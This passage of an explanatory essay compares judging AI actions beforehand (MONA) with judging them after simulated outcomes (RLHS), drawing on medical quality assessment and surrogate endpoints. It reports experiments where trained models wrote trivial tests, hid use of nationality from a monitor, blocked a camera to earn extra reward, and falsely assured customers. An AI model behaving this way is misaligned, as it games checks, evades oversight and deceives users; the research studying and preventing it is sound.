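The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed the trained models. Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and restricted it to one side. The restricted checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimates.

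A learner produces more of whatever its checker wrongly accepts. This makes the problem different from the shared errors of a panel of doctors, whose mistaken preference for one treatment doesn't make that treatment more common among the patients they are judging.

Occasional access to a perfect checker helped, though overseers who cannot check results don't have one. Using the checker at every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it at every second step.

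These experiments used one arithmetic task, artificial errors and at most 500 training steps, but similar failures occur with real model judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve replies containing phrases that typically open an explanation. After training against it, 94% of the learner's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In a medical study, a weak judge scored answers against a list of criteria. As training continued, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but even a strong judge cannot correct for criteria that leave out something important, and judges working without the list still preferred the original model's answers for 78% of prompts.

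The evidence on how much error training can tolerate is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on the 500 MATH problems with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but the model may have memorised many of the problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. Improvement on those problems is therefore weak evidence that an imperfect checker is good enough.

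## Should an action be judged before or after its consequences are seen?

Overseers should judge an action beforehand if they can tell a good plan from a bad one, and afterwards if they are better at recognising a good result. Judging beforehand removes an agent's incentive to tamper with later results, but it rewards actions that only look promising. Judging afterwards shows which promising actions turned out badly, but it rewards any action that produces a good-looking result, including those the overseer would have rejected. Simulating the consequences avoids a long wait, but the agent may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

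### The case for judging beforehand

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. At each step, such an agent takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after long deliberation, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. TAMER agents choose actions in much the same way, but Christiano was thinking about AI that might become more capable than its overseer. A powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction, but an approval-directed agent would accept it as long as the overseer approved of its doing so.

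Eleven years later, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps earn a high reward only when combined. A single-step hack needs one action, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations no person has seen before.

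Ordinary RL chooses each action for its own reward plus everything the agent can expect to earn afterwards:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(s_t) = \arg\max_a \Big[\, r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k} \Big]$$

where $T$ is the last step. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval:

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer at the time. Judging actions without seeing their results removes the incentive to tamper with those results, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

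### Identical rewards, different behaviour

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three experiments. Both methods received the same rewards at the same steps and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended mainly on the share of these tests it passed. The researchers told the first model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

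After about 500 training steps with ordinary RL, the model had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem that required a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same value. With MONA, which gave an easy test no credit for the program written after it, the model earned a lower measured reward but did better on held-out high-quality tests.

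The second experiment used synthetic loan applications. A model summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. By design, using nationality would improve the score, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary RL taught the model to let nationality influence its decisions without alerting the monitor. With MONA, nationality did not affect the model's decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

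In the third experiment, an agent pushed boxes around a 4 × 4 grid with a hole in one corner. Each box that fell into the hole earned 1 point, and each step cost 0.01. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box fall in. But the agent could block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, their totals are

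$$1 - 8 \times 0.01 = 0.92 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - 20 \times 0.01 = 1.80$$

An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore choose the hack. MONA's approval score was the total reward that a well-behaved agent could expect from the next position. If a push towards the hole leaves 7 steps to go and a push towards the camera leaves 9, the approval scores are 0.93 and 0.91, so the agent pushes towards the hole. MONA also corrected an agent that began training already blocking the camera every time, so it did more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

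These results show that scoring every step is not enough to prevent multi-step hacking. If training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns steps that look acceptable and set up a hack. But the experiments are small. Two had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three so that hacking would appear. A fourth experiment was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach bidders in an auction to collude, but the bidders never settled on colluding.

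### How good does the overseer's foresight have to be?

Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval scores in the camera experiment to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. Small errors can change which of two neighbouring positions scores higher, because their scores are close. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would reverse the order of 0.93 and 0.91 about 44% of the time.

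As the noise increased, the fully myopic agent failed more often. Extending its horizon by a few steps helped, because the horizon then included the actual reward for pushing in a box and the agent depended less on approval. When the horizon was too long, the agent found the hack. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate horizon let it do the task well without hacking. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. In a real task, developers wouldn't know how many steps a hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

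Random noise is also a fairly mild test, because an overseer who consistently overrates some kind of action would teach the agent to take it. A checker's systematic mistakes have the same effect.

With accurate foresight, MONA can do better than imitating an expert. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval score correctly predicts how well an expert would do from the next step onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every state. At each step, the agent can choose a better action than the expert would, and the score accounts for what the expert would do afterwards. If the score instead predicts how well an optimal policy would do, MONA finds an optimal policy.

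An agent judged before the consequences are seen may miss strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In the earlier example of two diabetes drugs, drug B is better than drug A only if the adviser then orders blood tests. A specialist who wouldn't think of ordering the tests expects drug B to fail, so the adviser learns to prescribe drug A. Similarly, MONA would be unlikely to produce a move as baffling as AlphaGo's Move 37.

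The specialist might approve drug B after predicting what the adviser would do next, rather than what the specialist would do. Farquhar and colleagues expect this kind of approval to be the right choice in many cases. The adviser could also explain that it plans to order the tests. But an explanation gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer, which makes single-step hacking more likely.

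A real overseer would probably have to train a model to supply most of the approval scores. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests this in the grid experiment. In the original project's published data, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time after ordinary RL. After MONA with perfect approval, it never hacked and showed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with a learned approval model, the agent also never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

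Heath's run is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and the agent rarely finished the task, so it had little chance to discover the hack. Also, the approval score was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. Training those predictors requires examples that someone has identified as hacks, but MONA is most valuable when nobody can identify them.

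### Would such an agent be useful?

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that judging actions before their consequences are seen can stop an overseer from unknowingly rewarding harmful behaviour in the outside world. But he suspects that an AI trained this way would be unable to do anything significant. He compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email without sending it. The employee wants the email to look good and doesn't care whether it helps the project, so all the useful direction has to come from the boss's ability to tell which emails would help.

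Rohin Shah, MONA's senior researcher, replied to similar doubts with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page, but would see the mistake at the next step and approve going back. Occasional errors would make the agent slower but not useless. Another reply was that outcome feedback might be worse, since an agent could probably fool a person more easily about the result of several weeks' work than about one step.

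The programming experiment is also evidence that MONA is useful, because the agent improved even though the model that scored its tests was no more advanced than the agent. However, the researchers had deliberately weakened the agent with their instructions, and checking a test is easier than supervising an invention. None of these replies answers Byrnes's main worry about projects where a useful step looks no better than thousands of useless ones.

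Byrnes also doubts that myopic training guarantees a myopic agent. Predicting an overseer's verdict often requires predicting what will happen in the world, so an AI might come to care about those later events even though training never rewards it for them. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA offers no guarantee. It removes one incentive for multi-step hacking, but an agent could still hack by accident or because of aims it acquired some other way.

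Developers have a more immediate reason to hesitate, which is that ordinary RL optimises the measured reward directly and so will usually score higher than MONA. Anyone who trusts the measurement will see the difference as a loss. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. But they warned against using ordinary RL to train an agent against a weak monitor, because this removes only the forms of misbehaviour that the monitor can detect.

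### Steps that only look good

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs, but such a penalty works only when somebody has anticipated the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, as long as developers keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. The right size depends on the agent, because a step that is harmless for a weak agent could be large enough for a very capable one to do serious damage.

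Even evaluators who honestly do their best may reward the wrong behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that reports whether some code is correct, and an evaluator who rewards reports that match the evaluator's own best guess. It proves that if the evaluator's errors follow a pattern the agent can learn, a sufficiently capable and robust agent is certain to generalise in an undesirable way. The theorem applies even to a single report, so shortening the agent's horizon would not help. The evaluator needs better information, and one way to provide it is to show what happens after the agent gives its advice.

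### The case for waiting

RLHF is close to MONA when raters judge one reply at a time, before anyone acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that judging replies this early rewards false optimism. A user who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how well it will work, and the advice itself can influence that prediction.

They compare two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind afterwards and $s$ the true state of the world. Let $U(s,z)$ be the benefit the user can expect in that world if they act on what they now believe. Then

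$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ stands for the user's own beliefs about the world and $P_W$ for the beliefs of a world model, a model that predicts what will happen. The developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so the AI's claims cannot change what it believes.

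Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and the one on offer has a 20% chance of having it. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief that it is 8K | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
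| False assurance | 90% | Buys it | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The false assurance is better than honesty when judged by foresight value but worse when judged by hindsight value. To capture hindsight value, RLHS (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation) simulates what the user does and what happens as a result, then asks for a rating. Simulation avoids the delay of waiting for real consequences and the ethical problem of exposing people to bad advice.

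### What happened in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer could not. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price.

The true utility of a conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet the requirement. If they bought a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. For example, if the two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores about 0.77.

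A large language model played the customers and also simulated the outcomes. It compared pairs of conversations with different chatbots and chose the better service, either straight after the conversation or after seeing a simulated outcome. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training in each setting. For a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B and trained with an RL algorithm, the results were:

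| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the customers were almost perfectly satisfied. Yet at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable, since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero. In one conversation from a related run, the chatbot claimed that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its information didn't specify the resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that did have 8K resolution.

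Immediate feedback did smaller but still severe damage with a method that learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons, where true utility was −0.51. Tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same contrast between immediate and hindsight feedback. Training with hindsight in the shop alone also made a model more accurate in separate tests for invented facts. Its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43.

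Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
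|---|---|---|
| Rating before buyers learned the truth | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, even though one chatbot led to much worse purchases. Their second ratings were clearly different. Collecting more ratings of the first kind would therefore have been a poor way to find the better chatbot.

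### How far can simulated hindsight go?

Whether a product has a particular feature is about the easiest consequence to simulate, but an AI that gives medical or career advice would need a simulator that can predict events over months or years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not be enough to simulate complex processes with many stages.

They also proved a bound on the harm from looking only $N$ steps ahead. If rewards range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, ignoring everything after that changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

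$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 points for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. This limit covers only the consequences that evaluators don't see. It leaves out errors in simulating the ones they do see, and those errors would probably grow the further ahead the simulation runs.

Simulated people also may not react as real people do. In a separate check, Liang and colleagues found that the large model chose the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, and made the same purchasing decisions 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, a model with a true agreement rate of 74% would still match the majority in all ten about 5% of the time.

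Later work on other tasks suggests that simulated people may not respond as real ones do. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated users with five AI researchers who had corrected a coding agent. The simulation recovered the exact preference behind a correction in only 66.8% of cases. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked language models to play students with a particular misconception. The models tended to abandon the misconception after feedback and solve the problem from scratch, even when the feedback addressed a different mistake. A simulated customer might likewise recover from misleading advice more easily than a real one, which would make the advice look less harmful than it is.

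Evaluators who judge in hindsight also see only what happened, not what would have happened after better advice. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two models had, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so a customer who never learned of the cheaper model would have no reason to complain, but the purchase's true utility was about 0.81 instead of 1. Liang and colleagues see this as a weakness of showing evaluators only the chosen product. They found better results when evaluators received full information about the outcome, but that information may be unavailable outside a simulation.

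### Why simulated outcomes helped in the shop but not with the loans

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a form of simulated hindsight, and it brought reward hacking back. In the loan experiment, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training did not change, and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval score. The model that wrote the summaries could no longer coordinate with its own future decisions, but it learned to write summaries that made the copy use nationality, even though its training was still myopic.

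Similarly, in RLHS, the AI gives advice, a simulated person acts on it, and the simulated result affects the reward. The world model does not receive the conversation as input, so the AI's words cannot directly make its forecast more favorable. They still influence what the simulated person does, which is necessary for the reward to reflect the effect of the advice.

This influence is harmless if the outcome score includes everything that matters. Steering the next decision-maker was useful in the shop because the chatbot could score well only by leading customers to suitable products at good prices, which was what they wanted. It was a reward hack in the loan experiment because the score measured the accuracy of decisions but left out the requirement to ignore nationality.

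Errors in the world model could cause similar trouble. An AI may have an incentive to exploit these errors even if, as Liang and colleagues point out, it has no incentive to distort them when it cannot influence them. Suppose the world model wrongly gives the television a 70% chance of having 8K resolution. Persuading the customer to buy it then has a simulated value of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, while an honest answer that puts them off has a value of 0. The good results with the chatbot's own, less accurate model suggest that moderate errors did little harm in the shop, though a more capable AI might learn where the errors are.

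| | Approval beforehand (MONA) | Ratings after simulated outcomes (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure it reduces** | Actions that set up or corrupt later results | Promises that the outcome would expose as false |
| **Failure it leaves** | A single action that looks better than it is | Actions that exploit the simulator or gaps in the rating |
| **What the overseer must be able to do** | Predict which actions will help | Recognise a good outcome |
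| **What the simulator must get right** | Nothing, as the method doesn't need one | How people will respond, and what will follow |

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, a single-step hack, and argue that hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible again. For future superhuman AI, they consider it safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks by helping overseers evaluate each action. Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as AI becomes more capable, because better world models should simulate outcomes more realistically. The two groups disagree partly about whether overseers' ability to judge actions or simulators' ability to predict consequences will keep up with the agents in training. Feedback based on real consequences would avoid the simulator's errors, but people who know how a decision turned out may blame or credit it for luck.

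### Using foresight and hindsight together

An overseer can judge some consequences of an action after seeing them and others in advance. For agents that operate a computer, Shah recommends showing the overseer what an action immediately led to, such as the page that opened after a click, and having the overseer judge later effects in advance. This avoids simple mistakes while leaving the agent little opportunity to influence distant results. MONA also allows intermediate designs in which the agent looks a few steps ahead for real rewards and relies on approval beyond that.

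The overseer could also delegate the prediction to experts or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But better forecasters can bring back the problems of hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues imagine traders noticing that a loan summary contains hidden information about nationality. The traders would correctly predict a high score without giving the reason, and the overseer would approve the summary based on their forecast.

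Overseers could also use foresight to filter actions and simulated hindsight to choose among those that pass. In the diabetes example, a specialist could first reject any dose that seems dangerous. A simulator could then show how patients would fare on the remaining doses, which might expose an overoptimistic recommendation. A dose the specialist had rejected could no longer be chosen, even if the simulator predicted an excellent average blood sugar.

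Neither the MONA paper nor the RLHS paper tests this combination, which would fail if the filter let the first step of a hack through. The loan summaries passed the monitor because the use of nationality became apparent only when the researchers changed an applicant's nationality and compared the decisions. A specialist who sees one recommendation at a time could miss a similar pattern.

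## What does medicine show about judging care by process or by result?

Assessors need far fewer patients to tell good hospitals from bad if they count the treatments given instead of the deaths, provided that trials have already shown which treatments work. Without such trials, experts can approve a drug that kills people, and an early measurement can make the drug look successful. Similarly, doctors' ratings of a medical AI's advice are quick to collect but show only that doctors agree with it. Death rates are convincing only if researchers measure them in patients whose care the AI influenced.

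### Structure, process and outcome

The usual terms, structure, process and outcome, come from a 1966 paper, reprinted as Donabedian (2005), *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*. Structure is the setting of care, such as a hospital's equipment and its staff's qualifications. Process is what doctors and nurses do, and outcome is what happens to the patient. Judging process is a form of action feedback. Judging structure resembles Ouchi's control by selection, since it assumes that good staff in a good hospital will provide good care.

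Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but listed several reasons not to rely on them alone. A death rate depends both on how much medicine can do for a disease and on whether the doctors did it, and an assessor often wants to know only what the doctors did. Some outcomes take decades to appear. An assessor also can't tell from a bad result which part of the care was at fault.

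Assessors who judge process can allow for what a doctor knew at the time. Donabedian mentions a hospital where the pathologist reported an overgrown womb lining in 60–65% of tissue samples, when the true figure was 5–8%. A surgeon who acted sensibly on those reports could score well on process while operating on many women who didn't need surgery.

Process scores depend heavily on the assessors' standards. In a study of hospital care, two reviewers agreed in 78% of cases on whether care was optimal, and in 92% after discussing their disagreements. Researchers also disagreed about how much weight to give each part of care. One team gave record-keeping 2 points out of 107, and another gave it 30 out of 100. Adding up points can hide a fatal mistake in otherwise excellent care.

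Donabedian wrote that following accepted standards has only a "conditional or interim validity". It is valid only if someone has shown, or will show, that the standards improve health.

### Counting treatments instead of deaths

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how much data it would take to detect a difference in care between two hospitals. They chose heart attacks because large trials had shown that aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors save lives. They assumed that 30% of patients would die without these treatments and 14% with the best possible use of them. They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients and 450 heart-attack admissions a year each. Hospital A used none of the treatments, and hospital B used some.

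| Death rate at hospital B (30% at A) | Data needed if assessors count deaths | Data needed if assessors count treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year (450 patients per hospital) | Under 2 weeks (12 patients) |
| 25% | 3 years (1,350 patients) | About 3 weeks (27 patients) |
| 29% | 73 years (about 33,000 patients) | 4 months (about 150 patients) |

In the middle row, hospital A gives none of the effective treatment and hospital B gives 31% of what it could, so the hospitals differ by 31 percentage points in treatment but by only 5 in deaths. The number of patients needed to detect a gap falls with the square of its size, so a gap six times as large needs roughly a fortieth as many patients. The reduction is slightly larger here because hospital A's rate of zero leaves less room for chance.

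Most of the assumptions made death rates look more useful than they are. In some of the trials behind these treatments, only 11% of untreated patients died. At that rate, the best treatment would prevent about 5 deaths per 100 patients instead of 16, and the comparison in the middle row would take roughly 5,700 patients per hospital, or nearly 13 years. Real hospitals also treat different patients, so a hospital with a high death rate can always argue that its patients were sicker.

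However, the calculation covers only treatments that trials have tested. Mant and Hicks acknowledge that death rates would be more useful if untested parts of care, such as the skill of the cardiac arrest team, had a large effect. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) likewise points out that outcomes can reflect all aspects of care. Studies of real hospitals have not settled how closely the two measures agree. A 2007 review, *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, found 36 relevant studies with conflicting results. One found lower death rates in hospitals that followed recommended practice more closely, but another found no such pattern.

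The figure of 27 patients also excludes everyone who took part in the original trials. Like the panel that chose between two treatments, the assessors start with knowledge, in this case from earlier outcome feedback. Mant and Hicks say that monitoring process is inappropriate if no evidence links the process to better outcomes.

### Drugs that worked on the monitor

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, companies developed drugs that suppressed these beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would save lives.

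The experts were less united than they appeared. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of the case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the companies held a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could count suppressed beats instead. The cardiologist who led it had financial support from drug companies and blocked several requests for a critical discussion. The FDA accepted suppressed beats as a measure, although several of its members acknowledged that suppression didn't guarantee a benefit. Companies later had the same favourable study published several times in different journals, so a doctor who counted papers would have mistaken one result for many.

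The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial finally tested whether the drugs saved lives. Researchers first gave each patient a drug and checked whether the extra beats decreased. They then randomised only the patients who responded, 1,727 of 2,309, to continue the drug or switch to a placebo (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Every patient in the comparison had therefore already improved on the measure the FDA had accepted.

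After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

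Before the trial, a specialist reviewing these prescriptions would probably have approved them, and a heart monitor would have seemed to confirm that they worked. The two kinds of feedback agreed because both relied on the same theory. Doctors couldn't easily have learned from experience that the drugs increased deaths. A doctor who treated 20 such patients would, on average, have lost between one and two of them in ten months, compared with about one without the drugs.

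Doctors can also apply a trial's result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts that flecainide is dangerous for the patients in the trial, but argues that doctors wrongly extended the warning to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

### How a proxy can point the wrong way

Suppressed beats were a proxy outcome, which medical statisticians call a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict test for such measures. In simplified form, the proxy $S$ must help to predict the true outcome $Y$, and once the proxy is known, the treatment $Z$ must add nothing to the prediction:

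$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

As a hypothetical example of a proxy failing this test, suppose a drug stops extra heartbeats in 90% of patients, while the extra beats stop on their own in 20% of patients on placebo.

| | Death rate if the beats stop | Death rate if they continue | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Placebo** | 2% | 6% | 5.2% |
| **Drug that only affects the beats** | 2% | 6% | 2.4% |
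| **Drug that also has a harmful side effect** | 8% | 12% | 8.4% |

In every row, patients whose abnormal heartbeats stop are less likely to die, so suppression looks like a good sign. In a short trial that counted only these beats, the last two drugs would get the same excellent score. The harmful drug fails Prentice's criterion because patients whose abnormal beats stop have a 2% risk of death on placebo and an 8% risk on the drug.

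Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. One possible cause is a harmful side effect. Another is that something else produces both the proxy and the outcome. For example, if a badly damaged heart causes both extra heartbeats and sudden death, suppressing the extra beats leaves the damage in place.

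The paradox can also occur when a treatment affects the proxy in some patients and the outcome in others. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in 60 of every 100 patients, who would have been fine anyway, and raises it by the same amount in the other 40, for whom high blood pressure is dangerous. Average blood pressure falls, but the drug causes deaths. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that even a perfect correlation between the proxy and the outcome would not rule out harm.

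Prentice's criterion is hard to use. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It also applies to groups of patients, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example that meets it even though the surrogate paradox still occurs for individuals. More basically, testing the criterion requires data on the true outcome, which the proxy was supposed to spare researchers from collecting. According to *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, a proxy may pass for one treatment and fail for another, so past success doesn't validate it for a new drug.

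Weaker conditions are enough to rule out the paradox for a population. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three:

- Patients with better proxy values tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts the whole range of proxy values upwards, not just the average.
- Among patients with the same proxy value, those who received the treatment do better than those who did not.

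The blood-pressure drug fails the second condition, and the harmful heart drug fails the third. A trial that measures only the proxy can test the second condition but not the third.

Researchers can reduce the risk by comparing many earlier trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use such data to estimate the probability that the next trial will find that a treatment improves the proxy but worsens the outcome. They also let this probability vary with patients' characteristics, since a proxy may be reliable for some groups of patients but not others. The estimate still assumes that the new trial resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a drug that works in a new way.

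### Learning from other doctors' patients

Developers of medical AI can avoid proxies by training systems on whether patients survive. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning system to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system learned from hospital records, and its reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* describes a similar system for mechanical ventilators, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death.

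These systems did not treat the patients in the records. To estimate how a new policy would have performed without risking lives, researchers often give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. In a basic version of this method, called importance sampling, each patient's weight is

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

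where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_{\text{doctor}}$ is the estimated policy of the doctors. Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular dose, and doctors choose that dose half the time. Over 18 decisions, one every four hours for three days, only about one patient in 262,000 would receive the recommended dose every time. All the others would have a weight of zero.

The sepsis results of *Smart Imitator* show the shortage of matching patients. Its best policy had an estimated death rate of 11.87%, compared with 21.36% for the doctors. But the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give a similarly precise estimate, was 860 for this policy and 37,915 for the doctors. For one of the other policies it was only 80. The study also estimated each policy's total reward, which should be higher than the doctors' if the policy is good. But four of the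 seven learned policies had a lower estimated reward than the doctors despite a lower estimated death rate.

Some researchers estimate an AI policy's death rate from the model's own predictions. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* grouped patients by the total reward the model predicted under their doctors' decisions, calculated the death rate in each group, and used this relationship to convert the AI policy's predicted reward into a death rate. If the model overestimates the benefit of a dose that doctors rarely gave, the policy will tend to choose that dose, and its estimated death rate will be too low.

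Larger databases would help with rare doses but not with information missing from the records. Suppose two groups of patients have identical readings, but doctors can see that one group looks much more ill. They give that group a high dose, which lowers its risk of death from 50% to 40%, and give the other group a low dose, on which the risk of death is 10%. The records show a death rate of 40% with the high dose and 10% with the low one. A learner using only these records would choose the low dose for everyone, and if doctors followed it, more of the sickest patients would die.

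Later work has mostly changed the algorithm or the reward. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*, replaced the core algorithm of a system from MIT and Imperial College London. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, wrote that the field still faced a "severe evaluation challenge". They added indicators from treatment guidelines to the reward, which brings in some of the expert knowledge that action feedback relies on. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* reported a lower estimated death rate than under the doctors' policy, but called for tests on data from elsewhere before any bedside evaluation. A trial is still needed after all of these changes, because the deaths in the records followed doctors' decisions rather than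 the algorithm's.

### Scores from physicians

Developers can also ask doctors to judge an AI's advice directly. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations OpenAI built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they still did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information.

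Rubric scores are available within minutes and can cover questions that no trial has addressed. However, they measure agreement with the physicians who wrote the criteria, not any effect on patients' health.

How much this matters depends on the evidence behind each criterion. Giving a point for recommending aspirin after a heart attack comes close to measuring lives saved, because trials have shown that aspirin works. But a rubric written by cardiologists in 1987 might have given a point for suppressing extra heartbeats. An AI trained to score well on that rubric could have recommended encainide more consistently than any doctor, and a trial later found that encainide increased deaths in heart attack patients.

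### A trial with patients

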